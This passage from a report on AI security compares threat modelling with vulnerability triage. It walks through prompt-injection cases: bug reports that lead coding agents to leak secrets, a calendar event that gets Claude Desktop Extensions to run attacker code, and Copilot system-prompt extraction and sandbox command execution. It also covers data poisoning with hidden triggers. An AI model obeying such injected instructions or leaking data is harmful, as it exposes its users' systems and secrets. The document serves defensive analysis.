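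Threat modelling doesn't require reproducing a failure, so it can include one that happens once in fifty runs or has never happened. The analyst still has to rate the failure's likelihood, often by guessing. The main advantage here is that threat modelling can identify controls that work however often the model fails. For example, if the database blocks a command, how often the model issues it hardly matters.

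### Steps that each look permitted

Some failures consist entirely of steps the system is supposed to take. Elad Meged, an engineer at Novee Security, tested coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the companies' own code repositories. In a typical attack, an outsider submits a bug report containing a few commands. The agent runs them because they only read data, then posts the output in the public discussion, as it always does. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) reports that Anthropic's agent leaked secrets this way.

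Meged sees prompt injection as only the delivery method. He thinks the flaw is that the software around the model classifies a command as safe early on, and later stages rely on that classification even though the circumstances have changed. For example, a command that reads a password is fairly harmless until something publishes the result.

A triager can easily underrate a report of chained weaknesses by rating each weakness on its own. SearchLeak, a Copilot flaw, consisted of three weaknesses that were not very worrying individually. Microsoft rated the whole chain Critical, according to CPO Magazine's *"SearchLeak" Copilot Vulnerability Chain*. If three researchers had each reported one weakness, the triagers might have given all three a low priority.

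Threat modelling suits this kind of failure because a data flow diagram shows what happens to the output of each step. Meged advises teams to trace every path where a later stage with different privileges uses something the agent produced or changed. In the booking business, tracing these paths would lead the analyst to the image leak through Telegram. However, most diagrams stop at the agent's permissions, and Meged finds that teams usually audit what an agent can do and overlook what happens afterwards.

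### Poisoned data that looks harmless

In the 2019 design-review document, Marshall and colleagues assume that poisoned training samples are outliers, and they base their countermeasures on that assumption. Besides the daily check for unusual shifts, they suggest removing suspicious samples and using Reject on Negative Impact, a method that discards samples that make the model worse.

Those checks are much less useful if every sample looks normal and the harm comes only from the combination, because a reviewer could approve every sample and still end up with a compromised model.

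Microsoft's 2023 rule for poisoning avoids this assumption. The test is whether the final model behaves differently than it would have without the poisoning, for example because a hidden trigger survived training. How individual samples look doesn't matter. The drawback is that the difference is hard to prove, because an outsider can rarely retrain a company's model to show it. Microsoft's current AI table no longer lists poisoning, so even a researcher with that proof would depend on a reviewer's judgement.

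A threat model can help with unlisted failures by covering recovery. The design-review document also includes the question of whether the team could trace a problem to the moment it entered the dataset. A team that can do this and restore an earlier model can recover from data poisoning it failed to recognise, but it first has to notice that the model is misbehaving. If the model behaves normally until someone uses a particular trigger, the team may not notice for a long time.

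### The dispute over Claude's desktop extensions

Companies also decline reports about failures they understand well. In February 2026, the security company LayerX published an attack on Claude Desktop Extensions, add-ons that let Anthropic's assistant use other programs on a person's computer. The attacker puts instructions in a calendar event. When the victim asks Claude to check the latest events and "take care of it", Claude downloads and runs the attacker's code.

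LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* attributes the vulnerability to data flowing freely from a low-risk tool, the calendar, to a high-risk one that can run any command. The extensions have full access to the computer and no sandbox. LayerX argues that calendar data should not reach such a tool until the user has agreed to it at least once.

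Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix* reports Anthropic's reply that the flaw "falls outside our current threat model". Anthropic said that users choose which extensions to install and what those extensions may do, and a spokesperson added that the victim must have given the tools permission to run without prompts. Roy Paz, the LayerX researcher, responded that he wants AI companies and their customers to agree on who is responsible for each layer of security. As of 10 February, Anthropic had not fixed the flaw.

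Anthropic and LayerX disagree mainly about what the user consented to. Anthropic is right that the attack needs a permissive set-up, which many users won't have. But someone who lets Claude run commands without asking probably means to allow only commands that serve their own requests. They may not realise that anyone who can put an event in their calendar can also get Claude to run commands, so LayerX has the better argument on consent.

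LayerX gave the flaw a CVSS score of 10, but the score doesn't help settle the dispute. If a rater counts the victim's request as user interaction, the score under CVSS 3.0 falls only to 9.6, which is still Critical. Anthropic could accept either score and still decline the report, because it would decide whether the flaw is in scope before rating its severity. Under Microsoft's severity table, an attack that performs privileged actions on another user's behalf is at least Important, so Microsoft might well have accepted a similar report about one of its own products.

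The dispute also exposes a limit of threat modelling. Every threat model leaves some things out, and a company can cite those exclusions to reject reports, as it can with the scope rules of a bug bounty. A business that installs the extensions needs its own threat model, because the attack is within the business's scope even if it is outside Anthropic's.

A similar disagreement followed in April, when OX Security reported that the Model Context Protocol (MCP), Anthropic's open standard for connecting AI assistants to other systems, lets attackers run code on vulnerable servers. Anthropic called the behaviour "expected" and declined to change the protocol, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability*. This leaves developers to protect their own products. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*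 (Matthews, 2026) reports that another group of researchers found dozens of flaws in software built on MCP. Developers had fixed the five that the researchers made public, but many of the others were still unfixed in November.

### The Copilot reports that Microsoft declined

Security engineer John Russell reported four problems in Copilot that Microsoft didn't accept as vulnerabilities. The security company TecnetOne describes them on its blog. Russell got Copilot to reveal its system prompt through both direct and indirect prompt injection. He also uploaded a forbidden type of file by encoding it as plain text, and ran commands in the isolated Linux environment that Copilot uses for code.

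Microsoft considered the reports out of scope under its published criteria. Its statement, which Mynavi News' *AIの脆弱性とは何か、Microsoftとセキュリティ研究者の間で論争に* (2026) reproduces in Japanese, lists possible reasons for such a decision: an attack may not cross a security boundary, may affect only the attacker, or may reveal information that isn't sensitive.

Some specialists defended Microsoft, arguing that language models can't reliably separate instructions from data. Russell answered that Claude refused the same inputs. This is a good reply to the claim that nobody could prevent the behaviour, but it doesn't show that the behaviour hurt anyone. OWASP's guidance supports Microsoft on the system prompt, since it treats disclosure as a problem only if the prompt contains secrets or enforces security rules. The two sides had not agreed by January 2026.

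Microsoft applied its rule consistently. The following month, Rubrik's researchers reported the ChatMate escape, in which their commands got out of the sandbox, unlike Russell's. Microsoft accepted the report, fixed the flaw by April and paid them $48,000.

Still, running commands inside a sandbox is a natural first step towards escaping it. There is no evidence that Russell's report would have led Microsoft to the ChatMate flaw. But a company that discards a declined report loses information a threat modeller would want, in this case that outsiders can already run commands one layer away from something valuable.

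### What outside reports can reveal

One advantage of triage is the reports it brings in. Researchers outside Microsoft discovered EchoLeak, SearchLeak, ChatMate and the Word attack in products that were already in use. Microsoft's design reviews had not prevented these flaws, whether or not they had considered them. Outsiders can also test the system as built, including network connections missing from the diagram.

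A report about one product can be a warning to the makers of others. In June 2025, Adir Gruss of Aim Security feared that attacks like EchoLeak would also work on agents that use MCP or Salesforce's Agentforce, according to Fortune (2025). The calendar attack on Claude eight months later followed the same general pattern: outside text reached an assistant that had more power than the person who wrote the text.

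Paying for individual flaws can hide the bigger problem. Anthropic paid Meged for each bypass he found and fixed it, but he learned from each fix where to look next. By the last round, he was recovering secrets without any outgoing connection to an attacker. He praises the company's fixes and payments but thinks paying for each bypass suggests the matter is closed when the underlying weakness remains. Google, by contrast, titled its advisory on his findings an update to its "Trust Model".

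### Catch-alls, escalation and revision

A triage guideline can prepare for unlisted failures, most simply by including a catch-all for reports that fit no listed category. Microsoft reserves the right to classify such flaws at its discretion, and it reviews every submission to its Copilot reward programme case by case. A report outside that programme's scope may still earn an award under a more general policy.

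Leaving unlisted failures to the reviewer's discretion means they can still be accepted, but it gives the reviewer no criteria for judging them. GitHub has a more useful rule for its coding agent. GitHub already knows that hidden text can influence the agent, so it asks researchers to show that the agent reached something outside its assigned repository, or that its changes took effect without the required review. Because the rule describes boundaries rather than particular attacks, it also covers methods that nobody has invented yet. This gives a triage guideline the main strength of threat modelling, though someone has to decide beforehand which boundaries matter.

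The shop with the refund assistant could write a catch-all rule: "Any other behaviour that pays out money, reveals a customer's data or changes an order without permission is Important until the owner has reviewed it." The provisional rating keeps an unfamiliar report from falling to the bottom of the queue, and the rule also covers accidents because it doesn't mention an attacker.

An escalation rule, such as the one in Microsoft's severity table for Windows, raises a flaw's rating if the flaw does more harm when combined with intended behaviour. In the calendar attack on Claude, reading an event and running a command that the user has allowed are both intended, but together they let a stranger run code on the computer. A triager applying the rule would therefore rate the report as remote code execution. The rule also helps with Meged's attacks if the triager follows the output to its destination.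 It can't help if the parts arrive in separate reports that nobody compares.

Teams can write a similar rule for repeated failures. If any researcher gets round a fix, the team could stop treating the flaw as an isolated bug and look for the design decision behind it. Under such a rule, Måløy's reworded prompt would have triggered a design review in April 2026, three months before the model upgrade also failed.

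Regular revision shortens the time a known failure is missing from the table. Microsoft promises to update its table based on trends in the cases it receives, but gives no schedule. If a team revised its table every three months and added each new attack at the next revision, an attack would wait about six weeks on average. Prompt injection waited at least 325 days. Revision can also remove useful entries, as happened with data poisoning, so a company that trains its own models should keep the older rows when it copies the latest table.

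## Which approach should a team use, and when?

Most organisations need both threat modelling and triage guidelines, but not for every system. A design checklist is enough when a system can do little harm before a person steps in. A full threat model is worth the effort when a system can act unsupervised and the harm would be hard to undo, or when the design is unlike any the checklist's author considered. A severity table becomes useful once reports arrive faster than a team can analyse them.

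### A decision procedure

The procedure below is a synthesis of the evidence on each method. No standards body has adopted it, and nobody has tested it.

1. If reports of flaws are waiting, sort them with a severity table before starting any new analysis, because somebody may already know how to exploit them.
2. If the design can still change, work through a design checklist and fix what it finds. If the team has bought a finished product, apply the checklist to what the team still controls, such as permissions, settings and connected data.
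3. Write down the worst things the system could do before a person could stop it. If any of them would be serious and hard to undo, remove the power that makes it possible or carry out a full threat model.
4. If the design is unfamiliar, carry out a threat model even if the checklist found little.
5. Fit the scope of the analysis to the people available. A team without security experience can start with its single worst harm, give the system fewer powers or pay for help.

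Step 3 combines autonomy with reversibility because neither is enough alone. An agent that renames photographs without supervision is harmless if it keeps the old names. Reversibility also depends on how quickly somebody notices a mistake. An agent that changes 200 records an hour can make up to 4,800 wrong changes between daily checks.

Expertise comes last because a team that chooses a method to suit its own inexperience will choose the lightest one for the systems it understands least.

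The procedure saves most of the work when few systems need the full analysis. Suppose a company has forty agents and five of them reach step 3 with a serious, irreversible harm. If a checklist takes one hour and a threat model takes 25 person-hours, as it did for the student teams, the company spends

40 × 1 + 5 × 25 = 165 person-hours

instead of the 1,000 it would need to model all forty. The risk is that a checklist wrongly clears a dangerous agent, as it could for the developer who trusts the sandbox. Step 3 gives the team another chance to catch this, because it asks about outcomes and not about the agent's properties.

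The four situations below lead to different starting points.

| Condition | Small firm processing email | Agent with write access to a database | Vendor with thousands of reports | Developer with valuable weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the design change? | Yes | Yes | Slowly, since customers already use it | Partly |
| Are reports waiting? | No | No | Yes | Few |
| Can the system act unsupervised? | Not if staff send every reply | Yes | Depends on the product | Matters less than who can reach the weights |
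| Can the harm be undone? | Not if data leaks | Partly | Depends on the flaw | No |
| Is the design familiar? | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| What expertise is at hand? | Little | Database engineers | A security team | Specialists |
| Where to start | Design checklist | Full threat model | Severity table | Full threat model |

### A small firm that processes email

Suppose a letting agency with six staff wants a language model to sort its email and draft replies. It rents the model through an API, which lets its software send text to the supplier's model. No Starch Press' *AI Threats* points out that a small start-up building on an API has a very different threat profile from a multinational that sells AI to clients with strict security requirements. The agency doesn't train a model, so it can spend little time on poisoning and model theft and concentrate on what an email could make the model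 do.

The main decision is whether the assistant may send replies itself. It already reads strangers' text and tenants' private data, so Meta's Rule of Two would forbid it to send messages unsupervised. If a staff member sends every reply, and the email program doesn't automatically load images or links in a draft, an hour with Shostack's eight prompts and a sketch of the system is probably enough. If the agency insists on automatic replies, it could limit them to a fixed acknowledgement with the opening hours, since an attacker gains nothing by triggering that.

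Longer assessments are a poor place to begin. Microsoft publishes a machine learning security assessment that covers everything from data collection to disaster recovery, and tells organisations without a working security programme not to start with it. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack*, which is about cryptocurrency companies, advises smaller organisations to start with a short test of basic controls.

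The agency can also use a free assistant from OWASP. According to ReversingLabs, it draws on more than 300 pages of OWASP guidance to identify threats and recommend defences. The assistant runs on Google's NotebookLM, so the agency should describe its system without pasting in passwords or tenants' details.

A firm that might get two reports a year would need only an address for reports and a catch-all rule covering money and tenants' data, rather than a severity table.

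### An agent with write access to a production database

A team should complete a full threat model before it gives an AI agent write access to a production database, the live one that customers depend on. Until then, the team should give the agent a read-only account, and the agent can practise its changes on a copy.

The analysis should start by sorting the possible changes according to how well the team could reverse them. Correcting a typing error in a booking is easy to reverse. The team can also restore a cancelled booking, but it can't take back the notice the customer received. Backups are of limited help because restoring one erases the genuine bookings made since then along with the agent's mistake. If the team backs up the database every 24 hours and receives 300 bookings a day, it could lose up to 300 genuine bookings.

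Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* treats deliberate constraints on irreversible actions, such as validation, policy checks or human approval, as a sign of success. It also warns that these controls add delay and work, which is a reason to reserve approval for the changes that need it. Another reason is that a supervisor who is asked to approve every small correction will soon approve them without reading.

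Approval also fails if the person can't see what they are approving. In February 2025, attackers stole $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, whose wallet required several people to sign each transaction. According to Trail of Bits, the attackers had tampered with the signing interface, so the signers thought they were authorising routine transactions when they were giving the attackers control of the wallet. People who approve an agent's actions can be misled in the same way. Trail of Bits also says a threat model could have prevented the theft, but that claim needs some caution because the company sells threat modelling and pieced together some details from outside.

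The approval screen should get its information from the database, not from the agent. An agent might mistakenly describe its command as "cancel old unpaid bookings". If the database first runs the command provisionally and reports "412 bookings affected, 380 of them paid", the supervisor can spot the error in seconds. The team could also set the database to block any command that affects more than, say, 50 records unless a second person approves it.

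Once the threat model is finished, the team can grant write access for one type of change at a time, starting with changes it can reverse.

### A vendor with thousands of reports

In March 2026, the bug bounty company HackerOne paused its programme for open-source software because AI-assisted researchers were finding flaws faster than maintainers could deal with them, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches Daybreak for AI-Powered Vulnerability Detection and Patch Validation* (2026).

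A vendor in this position needs a severity table first. If it has 3,000 reports and spends half an hour on each, including an attempt to reproduce the flaw, the work takes 1,500 hours. Full analyses at 25 hours each would take 75,000 hours, or about a year's work for 40 people.

The vendor should discard reports with no usable evidence, merge duplicates, reproduce what remains, and only then look up ratings. If too many reports are at the top level, the number of exposed customers is a better tie-breaker than a fractional difference in severity scores. SSVC would suit a vendor that wants each report to result in an action.

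A better ranking doesn't give engineers more time to fix things, however, and HackerOne's programme stopped because of a shortage of fixes. The vendor therefore also needs threat modelling, applied to products rather than individual reports. Suppose 60 of the reports describe different ways to make an assistant send data out through links in its replies. Engineers could write 60 patches, or analyse the design once and stop the assistant from producing links to outside addresses, which would also deal with any later reports of the same problem.

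### A developer with valuable model weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Theft can't be undone, because the developer can't make a thief delete every copy.

General ratings are a bad guide to the risk of model theft. The starter matrix in Microsoft's machine learning assessment gives model extraction a high likelihood but a low impact, while its severity table rates the theft of a confidential model Critical. Microsoft tells organisations to write their own matrix, and a company whose weights are its most valuable possession has to. Both ratings also mostly concern attackers who query a model, but an attacker might copy the file instead. No Starch Press' chapter identifies the jump host, the server through which administrators reach the production systems, as a key target for attackers who want to extract or modify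 a model.

The developer therefore needs a full threat model that covers staff, suppliers and ordinary servers as well as the AI. The best-known starting point is *Securing AI Model Weights*, which the research organisation RAND published in 2024 to help security teams at frontier AI companies update their threat models. RAND argued that an attacker who stole the weights could abuse them almost without restraint, and that adequate security would need investment well beyond the existing trend. The report sets out five security levels, each designed to withstand a stronger class of attacker, from amateurs to the most determined state operations.

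Those levels are still a good way to decide which attackers to plan for, which is also an early step in MATRA. But a developer should reassess how capable each class of attacker is. NIST's draft Cybersecurity AI Profile of December 2025 notes that AI lowers the barriers to cyberattacks, so a criminal group may now be able to do what only a state could in 2024.

RAND's later and broader *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) offers organisations layered safeguards for each phase of an AI system's life and pairs each control with the threats it addresses. For example, it lists model stealing among the threats reduced by restricting access to a model's interface to authorised users. The guide is useful for checking that no basic control is missing, but a developer who expects a state to attack should still decide which attackers to defend against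 before choosing controls.

The threat model can also help a team find low-effort controls that it would not find from severity ratings. Suppose the weights take up one terabyte and the developer limits the servers that hold them to sending out one gigabyte an hour. Copying all the weights over the network would then take about 1,000 hours, or six weeks, which gives the security team time to notice. The analyst would next ask who can change the limit and whether somebody could walk out with a disk.

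### How threat modelling and triage correct each other

A triager needs to know how confidential each kind of data is and which outcomes the business can't accept. A threat model provides both, but generic lists don't settle these questions. Microsoft's machine learning assessment, for instance, lists a model that takes in sensitive personal data under both "critical" and "high", so the reader has to choose. If the HIV clinic's threat model had recorded that being a patient is itself highly sensitive information, the triager could have raised the membership inference report above the Moderate rating in the table.

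Triaged reports, in turn, show where the threat model was wrong. Suppose the booking business adds its email allow-list and rates that route Low, which helps lower the risk of a data leak to 3. A researcher then reports that a customer on the list received other people's records. The developer should change the route's rating to High, which returns the risk to 9. Patching only that one email would leave the wrong rating in place, along with any decision that relied on it.

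A team can measure this by recording, for every valid report, whether the threat model already contained the harm and the route. If the model contained both for 14 of the last 20 reports, the other six show which arrows are missing from the diagram. The figure doesn't cover flaws that nobody has reported, but it gives the team an answer to Shostack's last question, "Did we do a good job?"

The threat model is also useful before any report arrives. Trail of Bits recommends using the model's scenarios to rehearse incident response and to decide what outside testers should examine.

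### When to reopen a threat model

A threat model describes a system at one moment, and AI systems change often. The following events should make a team look at it again:

- the agent gets a new tool or permission;
- the system starts reading a new data source, especially one that outsiders can write to;
- the team or its supplier changes the model;
- someone changes the system prompt or a security setting;
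- new people start using the system, for example customers as well as staff;
- a valid report or an incident involves a route that the model doesn't contain;
- several similar reports arrive, or somebody gets round a fix;
- researchers publish a new attack on a similar system.

Published guidance supports several of these triggers. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) and ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard based on it, both require threat modelling to cover the risks that arise when someone adds or updates a setting. They also recommend that developers treat a major update as a new version of the model and repeat the security tests. According to NIST's draft profile, even a small change to a model can introduce risks that nobody can predict without making the change and testing the result.

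A review for every setting would overwhelm a team that changes its product daily, but a short check is usually enough. The team compares the new diagram with the old one and looks for a new arrow, a new capability or a moved boundary. If it finds any of these, it reworks only the affected attack trees. If the model is new but the diagram is the same, it repeats its attack tests and updates the likelihoods.

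A team needs to define what counts as a cluster of reports, or nobody will act on one. It might choose three valid reports about the same component within 90 days. The threshold of three is arbitrary, and a vendor with thousands of reports would need a higher one.

Some changes go unnoticed, so it helps to review the threat model on a regular schedule too. Trail of Bits suggests updating threat models every three or six months, as well as after significant changes.

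### A product that combines both methods

OpenAI's Codex Security builds a threat model and uses it to rank flaws. The company released it as a research preview in March 2026, and its help page, *Codex Security*, still describes it as one.

Codex Security first reads a project's code and drafts a threat model that describes entry points, trust boundaries, sensitive data and important code paths. The team can edit this draft. The tool then searches for flaws and ranks them by their expected impact on that system. Where possible, it tries to reproduce each flaw in an isolated environment before reporting it. Finally, it proposes a patch for a person to review. It can also triage flaws from other sources, including bug bounty reports, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI wants AI to fix vulnerabilities, not just find them* (2026).

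The published figures all come from the vendor. OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* reports that the software scanned more than 1.2 million commits (saved changes to code) in 30 days and identified 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings. That is roughly one critical finding per 1,500 commits, few enough for people to examine. During the trial period, the rate of findings with exaggerated severity fell by more than 90% and the false positive rate by more than 50%.

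These improvements are hard to interpret without the starting points. If 80% of findings were false at first, halving the rate would still leave 40%. OpenAI also doesn't report how many flaws the software missed. Its list of fourteen CVE entries for flaws in widely used open-source projects is better evidence because outsiders can check the entries, but it shows only that some findings are real.

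By June, Codex Security had scanned more than 30 million commits in 30,000 codebases, and Help Net Security reports that OpenAI counted over 500,000 findings as fixed. The software classified findings as fixed automatically, so the number is better evidence of heavy use than of accuracy.

Codex Security's threat model is also much less detailed than one from MATRA. The sample in OpenAI's *Improving the threat model* is four sentences long. It describes an interface for changing accounts and lists areas for the software to focus on, such as login checks and file uploads, but it doesn't mention what the business would lose, which is rarely clear from code alone. The code may also contain no error in a case like the booking business, where the agent leaks data through an email tool that works as its programmer intended.

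When a user changes a finding's criticality rating, Codex Security can use the correction to refine its threat model. This automates the exchange between triage and threat modelling, which helps a busy vendor. But if tired reviewers keep downgrading a kind of flaw just to clear the queue, the software may learn to rank it low. To guard against this, a team can list the outcomes it considers unacceptable before reading the draft threat model, add them to the model, and check every few months that they are still there.

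### What current rules require

The UK code, the ETSI standard and NIST's draft all call for both threat analysis and the handling of reported flaws. Article 15 of the EU AI Act mentions neither, but a company would struggle to comply without some form of both.

| Document | Status | Threat modelling | Handling of reported flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK code of practice | Voluntary, January 2025 | Required by the code | Disclosure policy required, and patches where possible |
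| ETSI EN 304 223 | European standard, December 2025 | Required by the standard | Disclosure policy required, and patches where possible |
| NIST's Cybersecurity AI Profile | Draft guidance | Asks organisations to record threats, likelihoods and impacts | Asks for a process to receive and answer reports |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Law, for high-risk AI systems | Not named | Not named, but requires measures to respond to and resolve attacks |

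The UK and ETSI texts are almost identical. Both require developers and the organisations that deploy AI to analyse threats and publish a clear policy for reporting vulnerabilities. Their threat modelling should address attacks such as data poisoning and membership inference. If a developer can't resolve a threat, it must tell the organisations that deploy the system so that they can include it in their own threat models. This would apply even if the developer chose not to fix a known weakness.

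Neither text prescribes a method or a scale for ranking. ETSI defines threat modelling as a process to identify and address potential security threats during design and development, so the letting agency could probably meet the requirement by keeping a written record of the hour it spends with a checklist and a diagram. It would count as a "system operator" under the UK code, which covers organisations that only use other companies' AI. It would also need a disclosure policy, but a web page with an email address and a promise to reply might be enough.

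A voluntary code or a standard isn't legally binding in itself, although a customer can make it binding by writing it into a contract. ETSI gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to adopt its standard.

For organisations securing AI systems, NIST's draft profile gives identifying threats and their impacts the highest of three priority levels. It gives a process for vulnerability reports the lowest, because standard practice already covers it. For defence against attackers who use AI, the profile raises that process to the highest level, because such attackers can exploit flaws quickly and at scale. An organisation that publishes AI products and also fears AI-assisted attacks should presumably follow the higher rating.

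NIST has not finished this work and is still reviewing comments, according to the project's page, *Cyber SI Profile*. ("SI" stands for Super Intelligence, the term US agencies must now use for AI.) According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, the agency is also developing more detailed sets of controls for single agents, groups of agents and AI developers, which address model weights among other components.

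Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks such as data poisoning, manipulated inputs and attacks on confidentiality. The measures must suit the circumstances and the risks, and a provider can hardly judge these without analysing its system. Article 9 also requires a risk management process that continues throughout the system's life.

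The Act's high-risk category covers uses such as screening job applicants, so the booking agent and the letting agency's assistant would probably fall outside it. A provider of a high-risk system can't assume that meeting the ETSI standard satisfies Article 15, because the Act grants a presumption of conformity only for standards that the EU has formally listed for that purpose. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the high-risk rules, so a provider should check when they apply to its product.
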